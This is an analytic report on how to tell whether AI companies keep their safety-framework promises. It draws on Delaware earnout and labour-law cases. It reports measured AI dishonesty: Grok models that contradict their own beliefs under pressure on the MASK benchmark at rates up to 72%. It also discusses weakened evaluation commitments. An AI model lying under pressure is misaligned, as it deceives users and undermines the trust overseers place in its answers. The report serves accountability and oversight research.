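xAI, which makes the Grok models, published one of the most precise promises in any framework. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, gave "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as its criterion for deployment. MASK uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers first ask a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then ask again in a setting that pushes it to lie, and count how often it contradicts that belief.

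Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), a safety summary for a new coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Gallagher alleges that this broke the framework, and says xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The card contains no such claim and never mentions the threshold. In it, xAI reasoned that the result raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But xAI also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and said it ran most of its usual safety tests, including MASK, for that reason.

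On an ordinary reading, the release broke the promise, because the limit applied to "system deployment" with no exception for coding models. xAI's best counterargument is that the same document reserved its right to "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment. It added that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified, and a coding model could be such a type. However, if xAI could use this clause to override the limit whenever it liked, the limit would not constrain it. The framework's example was also much narrower, and involved giving a model with dangerous cyber skills to trusted parties who would use it for defence. If xAI did weigh the benefits against the test result, it did not record this in the card.

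The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters little for Grok Code Fast 1, because the text leaves little doubt, but it matters much more for the model xAI released the following month. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The framework did not specify whether the limit applied to a model as a whole or to each of its modes. A court that resolved this ambiguity against xAI would find a breach, since users could choose the mode that exceeded the limit. A court that insisted on fair notice would probably not impose a penalty.

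The same card also gives inconsistent accounts of the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. xAI had stated in the framework that it uses this prompt to instruct its models not to deceive users. It wrote in one passage of the card that it used this measure in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. With such an instruction, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. An assessor would therefore need to see the prompt that users actually got.

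None of this could have violated SB 53, which was not yet in force. But that December, xAI wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with the act and repeated the limit word for word, so a similar release in early 2026 could have led to a penalty. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, drops the limit and refers to acceptance criteria and risk tiers without giving numbers for them.

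A clear limit can still be a poor one. A model that lies in 49% of MASK's pressured cases would pass, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe. An assessor can establish that a company broke such a promise without learning much about how dangerous the model was.

### Google's "meaningful new capabilities"

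The dispute over Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think involves much looser wording. In version 3.0 of its framework, which was then in force, Google promised a further risk assessment for later versions of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The update's gain on the ARC-AGI-2 test looks material in any ordinary sense. Gallagher compared its 84.6% with Gemini 3 Pro's score, but the fairer comparison is with the original Deep Think, for which Google had reported 45.1% in November 2025. Even on that comparison, the score had nearly doubled in three months.

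Google's first answer was that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) partly supports this, describing Deep Think as an optional setting that improves problem-solving when the model is in use. Giving an old model more time to work on a problem arguably doesn't make it a new version. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that when Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, it said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind that model had first appeared in Deep Think. This is a marketing phrase and may not be technically exact. If it is accurate, though, the February update contained something newer than the model Google had assessed in November. In that case, Google owed a further assessment if the update contained a much-improved version of Gemini 3 Pro, and a full assessment if it contained a new model.

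Google has a stronger defence in the framework's proviso that the steps of a risk assessment did not "need to be repeated where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". Google could have kept its promise by looking at the new scores and deciding that November's conclusions still held. But the promise to reassess improved models would mean very little if Google could skip the assessment without looking at the scores. Read together, the two clauses required somebody at Google to consider the improvement and decide, before the launch, that the November assessment was still appropriate.

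Public documents do not show whether anyone assessed the update. Google later said that the update had passed extra safety evaluations, which suggests some review took place, but it did not say when the review happened or what it covered. The lack of a published report does not show that Google skipped the assessment, because the clause required an assessment but did not mention publishing it. SB 53 separately requires a report for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, which raises the same question of what counts as a version. If the clause is still ambiguous, reading it against Google means that a fresh assessment was due, but the requirement of fair notice probably rules out a penalty.

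Google rewrote the clause in April 2026, making it clearer in one respect and harder to enforce in another. In version 3.1, Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, which an assessor can check against training records. Google also describes a screening step, the "material capability change assessment", which it applies to versions of a model after further training and which should leave evidence. But a full assessment now also depends on Google's belief that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasoning. An outsider trying to prove a breach could start with benchmark scores under the old clause, but under the new one would also have to prove what Google believed.

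### How much of the wording is this vague

The fullest study of the question is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process, with the four areas weighted equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

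| Company | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used discretionary phrases for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

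These scores are at best a rough guide to enforceability. A framework loses marks for omitting a subject as well as for treating it vaguely, and xAI scored only 16% despite its numerical limit. The researchers assessed the companies' documents without checking their conduct, and other reviewers might score the same documents differently. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. The finding about vagueness is more robust than the rankings because the researchers published the quotations behind each score, so anyone can check them.

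### Writing a promise that outsiders can test

xAI could have avoided most of its dispute by promising not to release a model in any mode that scored 50% or more on MASK with the system prompt users would get. Its framework and Google's suggest several features that make a commitment testable:

- The trigger is a fact that an outsider can check, such as a score on a named test under stated conditions, and does not depend on what the company believes.
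- The text defines what it covers, including whether a new version, an added mode or a specialised product counts as a separate model.
- The company writes "will" for anything it wants others to rely on, and keeps "may" for real options.
- The duty has a deadline tied to an event, such as the first use by anyone outside the company.
- Any exception names the person who can grant it and requires written reasons before the release.
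- Each decision leaves a dated record, including a decision that an earlier assessment is still good enough.
- The text states what happens if the model fails the test.

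## Judging effort when no result was promised

No developer can guarantee that its tests will find every dangerous ability in a model, so some safety commitments will always be promises of effort. After working out what such a commitment covers, an assessor still has to decide how hard the company should have tried.

Judges often face this question in disputes over earnouts, in which the buyer of a company agrees to pay part of the price later, and only if the business reaches certain milestones. The buyer then runs the business, decides how hard to pursue each milestone, and saves money whenever the business misses one. An AI company's safety team is in a similar position to the sellers, because it depends on budgets and deadlines set by managers who may have to delay a release if its tests find a problem.

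### Best, reasonable and commercially reasonable efforts

Deal lawyers often rank efforts clauses by strictness, from best efforts through reasonable best, reasonable and commercially reasonable efforts down to good faith efforts. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, draw little distinction between them. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), a pipeline company had agreed to buy a competitor if its lawyers could give a favourable opinion on the tax treatment. Energy prices fell, the lawyers declined to give the opinion, and the buyer abandoned the deal. One clause of the contract required "commercially reasonable efforts" and another "reasonable best efforts". The Delaware Supreme Court read both as duties to take all reasonable steps towards the result, so a party could not comply just by not obstructing it. The buyer still won, because its conduct had not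 caused the lawyers' refusal.

In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, observed that the case law did not support lawyers' ranking of efforts clauses. Akorn, a generic drug maker, had promised commercially reasonable efforts to run its business normally until its sale closed. It then cancelled regular audits of its data. The judge found a breach, partly because such a company normally keeps checking that its data are reliable.

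English judges give the labels more weight. In *Rhodia v. Huntsman* (2007), the High Court suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to try only one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" requires it to try all of them. But even a strong promise of effort only requires a party to pursue the agreed result, not a substitute. In *RTI v. MUR Shipping* (2024), a customer had to pay a shipowner in US dollars, and American sanctions on the customer's parent company threatened to delay the payments. The customer offered to pay in euros and cover any extra cost. The shipowner refused and suspended the contract under a clause for events that "reasonable endeavours" could not overcome. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the shipowner because reasonable endeavours did not require it to accept something other than what the contract promised.

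In Delaware, a contract's own definition of effort matters much more than the label it uses. In the cases below, Johnson & Johnson, Cephalon and Alexion all promised "commercially reasonable efforts", but Johnson & Johnson had to match the effort it gave its own priority products, while the other two had to match the effort of a comparable company.

### What Johnson & Johnson promised and did

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion up front and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's robots reached ten milestones. Eight of these required clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and two depended on sales. J&J was also developing its own robot, Verb, which was behind schedule. Auris's managers worried that J&J would treat Verb as a rival to their operating-room robot, iPlatform, so they negotiated an unusually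 specific promise from J&J.

J&J had to match its "usual practice" for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage, as Justice LeGrow explained in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court's decision of 12 January. In setting its level of effort, J&J could take ten factors into account:

- safety and efficacy
- the risks of developing and selling the product
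- competing products
- patents
- the difficulty of getting approval
- the product's regulatory status
- legal proceedings
- recalls or halted trials
- advice from regulators and experts
- expected profit

A separate clause barred J&J from acting with the intention of avoiding an earnout and from considering the cost of the earnouts in its decisions.

This was an inward yardstick, which measures a company against its own practice. Such clauses usually favour the buyer, who may have low standards, but J&J had told Auris that its standards exceeded the industry's. The judges could also compare J&J's conduct with its work on Velys, an orthopaedic robot that was its one other priority device at a similar stage. The Velys team had started with a simple version, worked to aggressive deadlines and earned cash bonuses for quick clearances.

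J&J treated iPlatform differently. Within days of closing, it began Project Manhattan, a contest in which surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both iPlatform and Verb. Auris moved more than 80 people off their planned work to get a months-old prototype ready, and engineers patched it with temporary fixes that they would later have to undo. iPlatform won, but the trial judge held that the contest alone showed a breach, because a priority device would not have to compete for its survival.

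J&J then decided to combine the two robots and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. J&J's own financial update from September 2019 projected that combining them would cause a one-year delay. When the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separately, the chief financial officer replied that the figures improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". Gorsky approved the plan as a "good overall value case". The exchange was especially damaging because the contract expressly barred J&J from giving weight to these contingent payments, known as earnouts.

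J&J also dropped Auris's plan to win clearance for simple operations first, and aimed instead for a complex gastric bypass. In April 2020 it wrote the value of the milestones down to zero, which produced a gain of about $984 million. Two months later it replaced the staff bonuses tied to the milestones with a single bonus for a later, vaguer target. Executives told employees the milestones had been "canceled". J&J shelved iPlatform at the end of 2021 without submitting it for approval.

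Johnson & Johnson's *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) gives a different account, putting direct spending on the robot at $1.25 billion or more and saying the company added hundreds of engineers and bought two supporting businesses. According to J&J, the robot never became safe enough to test on a living person. But Vice Chancellor Will, the trial judge in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024), found that the technical problems were expected and solvable, and that J&J had thought up this defence only after the sellers sued. She also found that much of the money J&J cited had gone to Verb and other projects. On appeal, LeGrow agreed that what matters is how a party uses its resources towards the promised goal, not the size of its budget.

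### Why J&J's discretion did not save it

J&J argued on appeal that the ten factors preserved its business judgment and that any of them could outweigh the need to reach a milestone. It said that Project Manhattan investigated safety and competitiveness, that combining the robots reduced risk, and that the new bonuses reflected developments at the FDA.

The Supreme Court rejected this because of the clause's structure. The clause first required J&J to match its efforts for priority devices in trying to achieve the milestones. The ten factors only let J&J adjust its efforts within that limit. If profit or competition could justify any decision, the word "priority" and the ban on considering the earnouts would add nothing to the contract.

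The factors did help J&J with Auris's other robot, Monarch. One milestone depended on FDA clearance of a catheter for use in the lung, and a patient had died after treatment with it in a clinical study. J&J tried to persuade the FDA that another trial was unnecessary, but failed and missed the deadline. The courts found no breach of the efforts clause because J&J had chosen a reasonable route to the milestone. With iPlatform, it had knowingly made the milestones harder to reach for the sake of other goals.

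If a safety framework lets managers weigh "various factors", as xAI's did, LeGrow's reasoning would allow them to use those factors to choose between two sound ways of testing a model, but not to choose a test they knew would probably miss the danger. A company that wanted its managers to be free to drop the goal would have to say so, which would at least warn readers that the promise was weak.

### What the implied covenant could not add

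The trial judge had also used the implied covenant to fill what she saw as a gap in the contract. iPlatform's first milestone, worth $400 million, required "510(k)" clearance, a relatively quick route for devices that resemble one already on the market. In August 2019, the FDA told J&J and Auris that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use that route for their first clearance. The robots would need another route, later confirmed as "De Novo" review, which is for novel devices and usually takes longer. The trial judge found that the change made little difference to iPlatform's cost or timing. She held that the parties had not provided for the change, and that J&J therefore had a duty to pursue De Novo approval.

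The Supreme Court reversed this part of the ruling. Courts can use the covenant to fill a gap only if the parties could not have anticipated the event, and failing to think of it is not enough. The FDA had warned Auris in October 2018 that it was unclear whether iPlatform could use the 510(k) route. The parties still named only that route in all eight regulatory milestones, when they could easily have written "or any alternative pathway". The court therefore held there was no gap to fill.

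However, J&J still had to try for the later milestones. These also required 510(k) clearance, but the company could have got De Novo approval for a first use of the robot and then used that version as the existing device in later 510(k) applications. Its express promise of effort therefore included this intermediate step, even though the contract never mentioned it.

The damages depended on how likely success had seemed at the time of the merger. Based on the two sides' own estimates, the trial judge put the chance of reaching the first milestone at 75%, so the damages for missing it were $300 million (75% of $400 million). Five other milestones, worth $150 million each, had an 80% chance, which added $600 million in damages. The reversal removed the $300 million but left the $600 million and a fraud award of about $61 million. The fraud award was made because Gorsky had presented the catheter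 milestone as almost certain without disclosing the patient's death. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, and the rest was presumably interest.

A safety framework is usually not a contract, so the implied covenant does not directly apply to it, but the same reasoning is useful when a framework seems to have a gap. Suppose a framework sets a limit based on one named test, and the test's makers withdraw the test. If the company could have foreseen the withdrawal and provided for a replacement, an assessor should not simply move the limit to another test.

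Delaware courts also use the covenant to limit how parties use the discretion a contract gives them. In *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms* (1948), a contract let an underwriter cancel a sale if "in its absolute judgment" market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The Delaware Supreme Court held that even this judgment had to be sincere and honest. By analogy, when Google's reviewers decide whether a model's remaining risk is "acceptable", an assessor can ask whether they really considered the evidence, even if Google never defined the word.

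### Measuring a company against others

An outward standard compares a company's efforts with what other companies would have done. Courts have had trouble finding companies similar enough to compare, though the standard sounds more objective. In 2010, the drug company Cephalon bought Ception, whose main asset was an antibody that might treat both asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. Cephalon paid $250 million and agreed to pay up to $400 million more if regulators approved the drug for both conditions. It had "complete discretion" over the business, provided it made the efforts of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise".

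Regulators approved the drug for asthma, and the sellers received $200 million. Cephalon gave up on the other condition after it had spent more than $7.5 million and the FDA had rejected three proposals. The sellers pointed to larger companies, including Sanofi and Regeneron, that had kept working on treatments for it. In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Glasscock, 2024), the judge had first considered comparing Cephalon with real companies, but after the trial he found this "unworkable" because no other company faced the same conditions. He instead asked whether a reasonable company in Cephalon's position would have gone ahead out of self-interest, counting all the costs, including the milestone payments, and found that it would not have. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in a short order by Justice Traynor in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025).

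The sellers won under another outward clause that year, in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Zurn, 2024). Alexion had paid $400 million for Syntimmune, which was developing a treatment for autoimmune diseases, and promised up to $800 million more for eight milestones. For seven years, it had to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach them. In July 2021, the much larger AstraZeneca bought Alexion after promising investors $500 million a year in savings. Within three weeks, Alexion paused a trial that was due to treat its first patient the following week, and in December it ended the programme.

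Alexion cited worrying data from another trial. But an outside immunologist it had hired concluded in November that the data did not justify stopping, and tests showed that a monkey's death did not indicate a danger to humans. The night before the decision, one executive wrote in his notes that the team believed in the drug and wanted to continue. The judge held that ending the programme broke the promise. She treated the savings target as an "idiosyncratic corporate objective" that a typical company would not have followed, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Earnouts*. In a separate ruling in June 2025, the court awarded the sellers more than $180 million in damages, Goodwin (2025) reported.

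The outward yardstick therefore excused Cephalon's business decision, which most companies in its position would have made, but not Alexion's, which it made for reasons of its own. This distinction would help an assessor judge an AI company that shortened its safety tests to meet its stock market listing date. It would help much less if the company did so to keep up with a competitor, because every leading developer is under that pressure.

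### A promise not to sabotage

Some buyers promise almost no effort. When Medtronic bought Companion Medical, which made smart insulin pens, it agreed to pay another $100 million if it sold at least 85,000 pens at an average price of $400 or more within a year. Medtronic kept sole discretion over the business and promised only to take no action "intended for the primary purpose of frustrating" the payment.

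In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Medtronic Minimed, Inc* (2024), the sellers of Companion alleged that Medtronic had delayed hiring salespeople and waited to launch its marketing campaign until just after the period for earning the payment ended. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim before trial. A law firm's *M&A/PE Briefing* (2024) explains that the judge accepted that Medtronic may have been content to miss the target, but held that it had no duty to try to reach it. The sellers would have had a stronger case if Medtronic had treated Companion's products worse than its own, or had cut sales incentives just as the target came within reach.

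A similar safety promise would be nearly useless. A company could understaff its evaluation team for years, and to show a breach, an assessor would have to prove that the company did so mainly to avoid finding a dangerous capability rather than to save money.

### Applying the yardsticks to safety tests

Suppose a company promises to make an effort to find out, before each release, whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. An assessor would look for different things depending on how the company defined the effort.

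| The company promised | The assessor compares | Evidence of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the effort it gives its priority products | staff, computing time and deadlines for the tests with those for its latest major product | Testers waited three weeks for computing power that the product team got in a day. |
| the effort of a company with similar resources | its tests with those that comparable developers run, or that a sensible company in its position would run | It skipped an affordable test that most comparable developers use. |
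| not to act mainly to avoid a bad result | the reasons for each decision about testing | A manager cut the tests short after early results came close to the threshold. |

The inward yardstick, which compares a company's effort with its own conduct elsewhere, is the most useful of these for large AI companies. They have ample money, skilled staff and computing power, and their treatment of important products shows how they behave when they want something done. Most of the evidence is in ordinary business records, so the assessor doesn't need confidential information from competitors. The result depends, though, on which of the company's practices the assessor uses for comparison. If a company promised only its "usual practice" for safety tests, and that practice was poor, it could keep the promise with poor tests.

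An outward standard needs more adaptation. The judge in *Himawan* asked what a company would do in its own interest, which works when two businesses are dividing a profit. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a developer acting in its own interest might test too little. Regulators should instead compare the company with a developer that takes the danger to the public seriously.

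Whichever standard applies, a framework could usefully include a promise like J&J's not to consider the cost of the earnouts. A company could promise that nobody will consider the cost of extra safeguards or a delay when deciding how to test, which would ease the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. The company could still consider those costs later, when it decides how to respond to the result.

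### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023, OpenAI made a promise that looked much easier to check. On 5 July it announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and research teams at AI companies compete for it.

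The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never come close to giving it 20%. That August, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI also told US senators that the pledge had never been meant for one team alone.

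OpenAI named a quantity in its pledge, which is better than promising "reasonable efforts", but it didn't say how to calculate it. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge could have meant using 20,000 of them for alignment throughout the four years, or using a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years, which averages 5,000 chips. If its supply later grew to a million chips, 20% of the new total would be 200,000. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

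Altman's version also changed the purpose. Safety work across a company can include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which is not research on controlling superhuman systems. OpenAI's original announcement described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current products. It also said that other teams would contribute, which supports OpenAI's side. An assessor should therefore count alignment research by any team, but not all safety work.

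Several records would settle most of the dispute:

- supply contracts and chip inventories from 5 July 2023, to establish the total
- logs of which projects used the chips, with enough detail to separate alignment research from product work
- requests for computing power from alignment researchers and product teams, with the dates and reasons for each decision
- any internal document from 2023 that explained the calculation or set a schedule

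Regulators could also use the requests to compare how a company treated its safety and product teams. Refusing a safety team's request is weak evidence of bad faith if every team was short of chips, but much stronger evidence if product teams usually got what they asked for.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it is too early to say it has missed the total. Alexion made a similar argument when its sellers sued with years still to run, and the judge rejected it because the company owed persistent effort throughout the period. OpenAI's position is somewhat stronger because it promised a total without saying how much it would provide each year. Even so, giving the team far less than 20% for ten months and then closing it would be hard to reconcile with the announcement, unless alignment researchers elsewhere in the company received the rest. The public evidence gives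 serious reason to doubt that OpenAI kept the pledge, but does not prove a breach.

### When the whole industry does little

Comparing a developer's effort with that of its peers is a weak test if every developer makes little effort. A company could skip an important precaution and point out that its competitors skip it too. Each company would then have a reason to do no more than the others, since extra effort by one would raise the standard for all. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* refused to let an industry set its own standard of care in this way, but that was a negligence case, and a company that promised only to match its peers could say that it had kept its promise.

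An assessor can partly answer this objection by comparing a company with the best existing practice instead of the average. In Stelling and colleagues' study, a framework that combined the best existing commitments would have scored three times the median. If one developer already runs a test at reasonable cost, another with similar resources would struggle to argue that the test is impractical. However, this standard is limited to the best that someone in the industry has tried. It might also discourage companies from trying new precautions if their competitors complained that each one created a duty for everyone.

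Measuring a company's effort against its own priorities avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on competitors. But it can't show whether a well-funded test is any good, since a company could give its evaluators everything they asked for and still use a method that specialists know to be unreliable. An assessor would therefore do best to judge the company's resources against its own priorities, and its methods against the best practice elsewhere, unless its promise clearly calls for something else. Regulators who want precautions that no company has yet taken would have to require them directly.

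## Telling real performance from a show of it: the law of good faith bargaining

An assessor also has to work out whether the company ever meant the tests to affect its decision. Comparing its testing budget with other companies' would not show whether its managers had fixed the release date before the first result came in. This kind of question has long come up in American labour law, because the law requires employers to negotiate with unions that many of them would rather not have.

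### A duty to negotiate but not to agree

Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to confer in good faith, but it does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. Congress added that limit in 1947, after a House committee complained that the National Labor Relations Board was using the good faith test to decide what employers should concede, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *H. K. Porter Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1970).

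The Board therefore supervises how the parties negotiate and leaves the terms to them. A strong employer may bargain hard, refusing to improve a harsh offer because it expects the union to give in, but the same refusal is surface bargaining if the employer wants the talks to fail. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that "in few other instances is the task of judging so difficult".

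Justice Felix Frankfurter tried to distinguish real bargaining from a show of it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956). He wrote in a separate opinion that good faith is "inconsistent with a predetermined resolve not to budge from an initial position" but can coexist with stubbornness and even with what an outsider would call unreasonableness. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Reed & Prince Mfg. Co.* (1953), the First Circuit required at least "some reasonable effort in some direction" to settle the dispute.

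### Acts that break the duty whatever the motive

Some conduct breaks the duty to bargain even if the employer is sincere. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), a steel company was negotiating with a new union of its technical employees when it changed several of the terms under discussion without consulting the union. It cut paid sick leave from ten days a year to five but let employees carry over more unused days, gave merit raises to 20 of its roughly 50 employees, and announced a system of automatic raises. An appeals court held that the Board had to find bad faith in the negotiations before it could find a violation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that an employer that makes such changes during negotiations avoids the duty to negotiate much as if it had refused to talk, so the Board does not have to prove a motive.

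The Court also explained that such changes might make it hard for the union to decide what to ask for, since some employees would prefer the new sick leave plan and others the old one. The automatic raises were more generous than the company's latest offer to the union. The Court treated that as conclusive evidence of bad faith in any case, because it was inconsistent with wanting an agreement.

Judges disagree about how far this rule extends. In the D.C. Circuit's *Troutbrook Company LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024), the owner of a sixty-room hotel in Brooklyn insisted on settling subjects such as working hours and non-discrimination before it would discuss pay. The two sides met six times by teleconference over 11 months, with a seven-month break for the pandemic, and agreed on nothing. The company never made a proposal on wages, health benefits or retirement, and admitted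 at the third meeting that it had not discussed them internally. Its lawyer said he had negotiated more than 200 labour contracts, and that both sides usually agreed to this order.

Two of the three judges upheld the Board's finding of a violation. They held that it didn't matter whether the company sincerely wanted a contract, because under *Katz* a refusal to negotiate over pay is unlawful in itself. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, arguing that the Board had in effect treated an initial delay as an automatic violation and ignored the circumstances. The union had opened with a 157-page industry-wide contract and kept returning to it, the pandemic had cut the hotel's workforce from thirty to about eight, and the union had filed its charge after only 147 minutes of talks.

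The majority replied that the company had kept to its approach long after it was obviously blocking progress. That seems the better reading of these facts, but it also partly supports Rao's argument. Putting off a subject for a few weeks differs from refusing to discuss it, and the Board had accepted a similar delay of just over a month in an earlier case. Even a rule that ignores motive may therefore need some context to tell a refusal from a postponement. The same problem would arise with a developer that releases a model and says the promised safety report will follow.

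### Inferring motive from the whole of the conduct

If no single act settles the matter, the Board has to work out what the employer intended. Employers rarely admit to bad faith, so the Board considers the totality of conduct, meaning everything the employer did at and away from the bargaining table. In *Atlanta Hilton & Tower* (1984), it listed the usual signs:

- delaying tactics
- unreasonable demands
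- changes to working conditions without negotiation
- attempts to bypass the union and deal with employees directly
- negotiators without enough authority
- withdrawal of terms the parties had already agreed
- arbitrary scheduling of meetings

The Board may also consider what managers say outside bargaining, such as a threat to close a plant if its workers unionise. Most of these signs are only evidence of a violation. The Board has repeated the point from *Atlanta Hilton* that insisting on a position "is not of itself a refusal to bargain in good faith".

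Holding many meetings does not prove good faith either. Continental Insurance held about 27 bargaining sessions with the union for its claims staff in New York City and Newark between December 1969 and June 1971, without reaching a contract. In *Continental Insurance Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974), the Second Circuit upheld the Board's finding that the company had never intended to reach a contract.

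The company had insisted on separate talks for the two offices, which made bargaining take twice as long, although one lawyer represented it in both and the union's proposals were almost the same. For four months the company opposed any severance pay, even though it was already paying severance to employees who left. It offered smaller raises than it had given the year before. It also transferred six employees to a new office without telling the union.

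Under the company's proposal on strikes, the union could strike only if the company had broken the contract, and once a strike began, an arbitrator chosen by the company alone would decide whether the company had broken it. The court agreed that this would have left employees worse off than having no contract. That comparison is useful because the Board can make it without deciding what fair terms would be. A union has little reason to sign a contract that leaves its members with fewer rights than they already have, so an employer that insists on one probably does not expect the union to sign.

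The court accepted that some of these positions would not have proved bad faith on their own. The company eventually withdrew or softened some of its more extreme proposals, but only after using them to delay the talks.

### When a company says it cannot

Parties also have to be honest about their reasons. In *Truitt*, a union asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour, and the company answered that anything above 2.5 cents would put it out of business. The union asked to have an accountant examine the books, but the company refused, saying the union had no right to the information. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board could treat this refusal as evidence of bad faith, because a claim important enough to make in negotiations is important enough to need "some sort of proof of its accuracy". The Court did not hold that every such refusal shows bad faith, and the Board had asked only for reasonable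 proof.

An employer can avoid the rule in *Truitt* by saying it is unwilling to pay, rather than unable. PSAV, which provides audio-visual services at hotels, did this in negotiations with its technicians' union in Washington state. The union opened by asking for raises of 73% to 120%. PSAV's lawyer said agreeing would be "suicide" and would put the company "underwater", so the union asked for its financial records. The lawyer then wrote that PSAV was refusing to pay a rate that would harm its business, and was not claiming to lack the money. In *International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees v. National Labor Relations Board* (Hunsaker, 2020), a federal appeals court held that this letter withdrew the original claim, so PSAV no longer had to prove it.

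The same court upheld the Board's finding that PSAV had engaged in lawful hard bargaining. PSAV never changed its wage offer, but it explained how it would set each employee's pay and promised not to cut anyone's current wages. Its discipline proposal gave employees more protection than they had, since PSAV could previously dismiss them for any reason. The two sides also agreed on several lesser terms. PSAV's chief executive told employees in Philadelphia that the Washington talks had reached a stalemate, but he made no threats, and the union had already broken off the talks.

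PSAV did break the law in one respect, by withholding its hotel contracts and other information relevant to wages. The Board did not count this as a sign of bad faith because the company had explained its refusal and reasonably, though wrongly, believed it was entitled to refuse. The union had not challenged the explanation, and it charged PSAV with bad faith after only four bargaining sessions, which the Board considered too few to test whether the company would compromise.

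### One record, two verdicts

Under the totality test, decision-makers can read the same record differently. George Washington University Hospital had negotiated each of its two previous contracts with its service workers' union within a week, without lawyers. For the next contract, the two sides met thirty times between November 2016 and October 2018. The hospital wanted the right to discipline employees without cause, subcontract their work without limit and change their benefits at any time. It also proposed banning strikes and ending binding arbitration, so that an employee who lost their job could get only non-binding mediation.

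In April 2021, a majority of the Board called this lawful hard bargaining. According to the law firm Proskauer, the majority stressed that the hospital had repeatedly invited counterproposals and the union had rarely made any. The firm predicted that a different Board would decide the case differently. The Board cancelled the decision in 2023 after learning that one member of the majority owned shares in a healthcare fund that had invested in the hospital's parent company. A new panel then found surface bargaining in the NLRB's *District Hospital Partners, L.P. d/b/a The George Washington University Hospital* (2024).

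The following year, the D.C. Circuit upheld the new finding in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025). The judges gave weight to the fact that the hospital went back to nearly all of its original wording on one proposal after the union had accepted 22 of its 26 parts. The hospital had also offered arbitration for dismissals, then withdrawn it. Taken together, its main proposals would have left employees with fewer rights than they had without a contract. The hospital dropped the strike ban only after the union filed its charge, and the court held that an employer "cannot erase bad faith by offering concessions only after legal intervention". Law360's *NLRB v. District Hospital Partners, L.P., et al* (2025) reported that the hospital asked the full court in August 2025 to reconsider.

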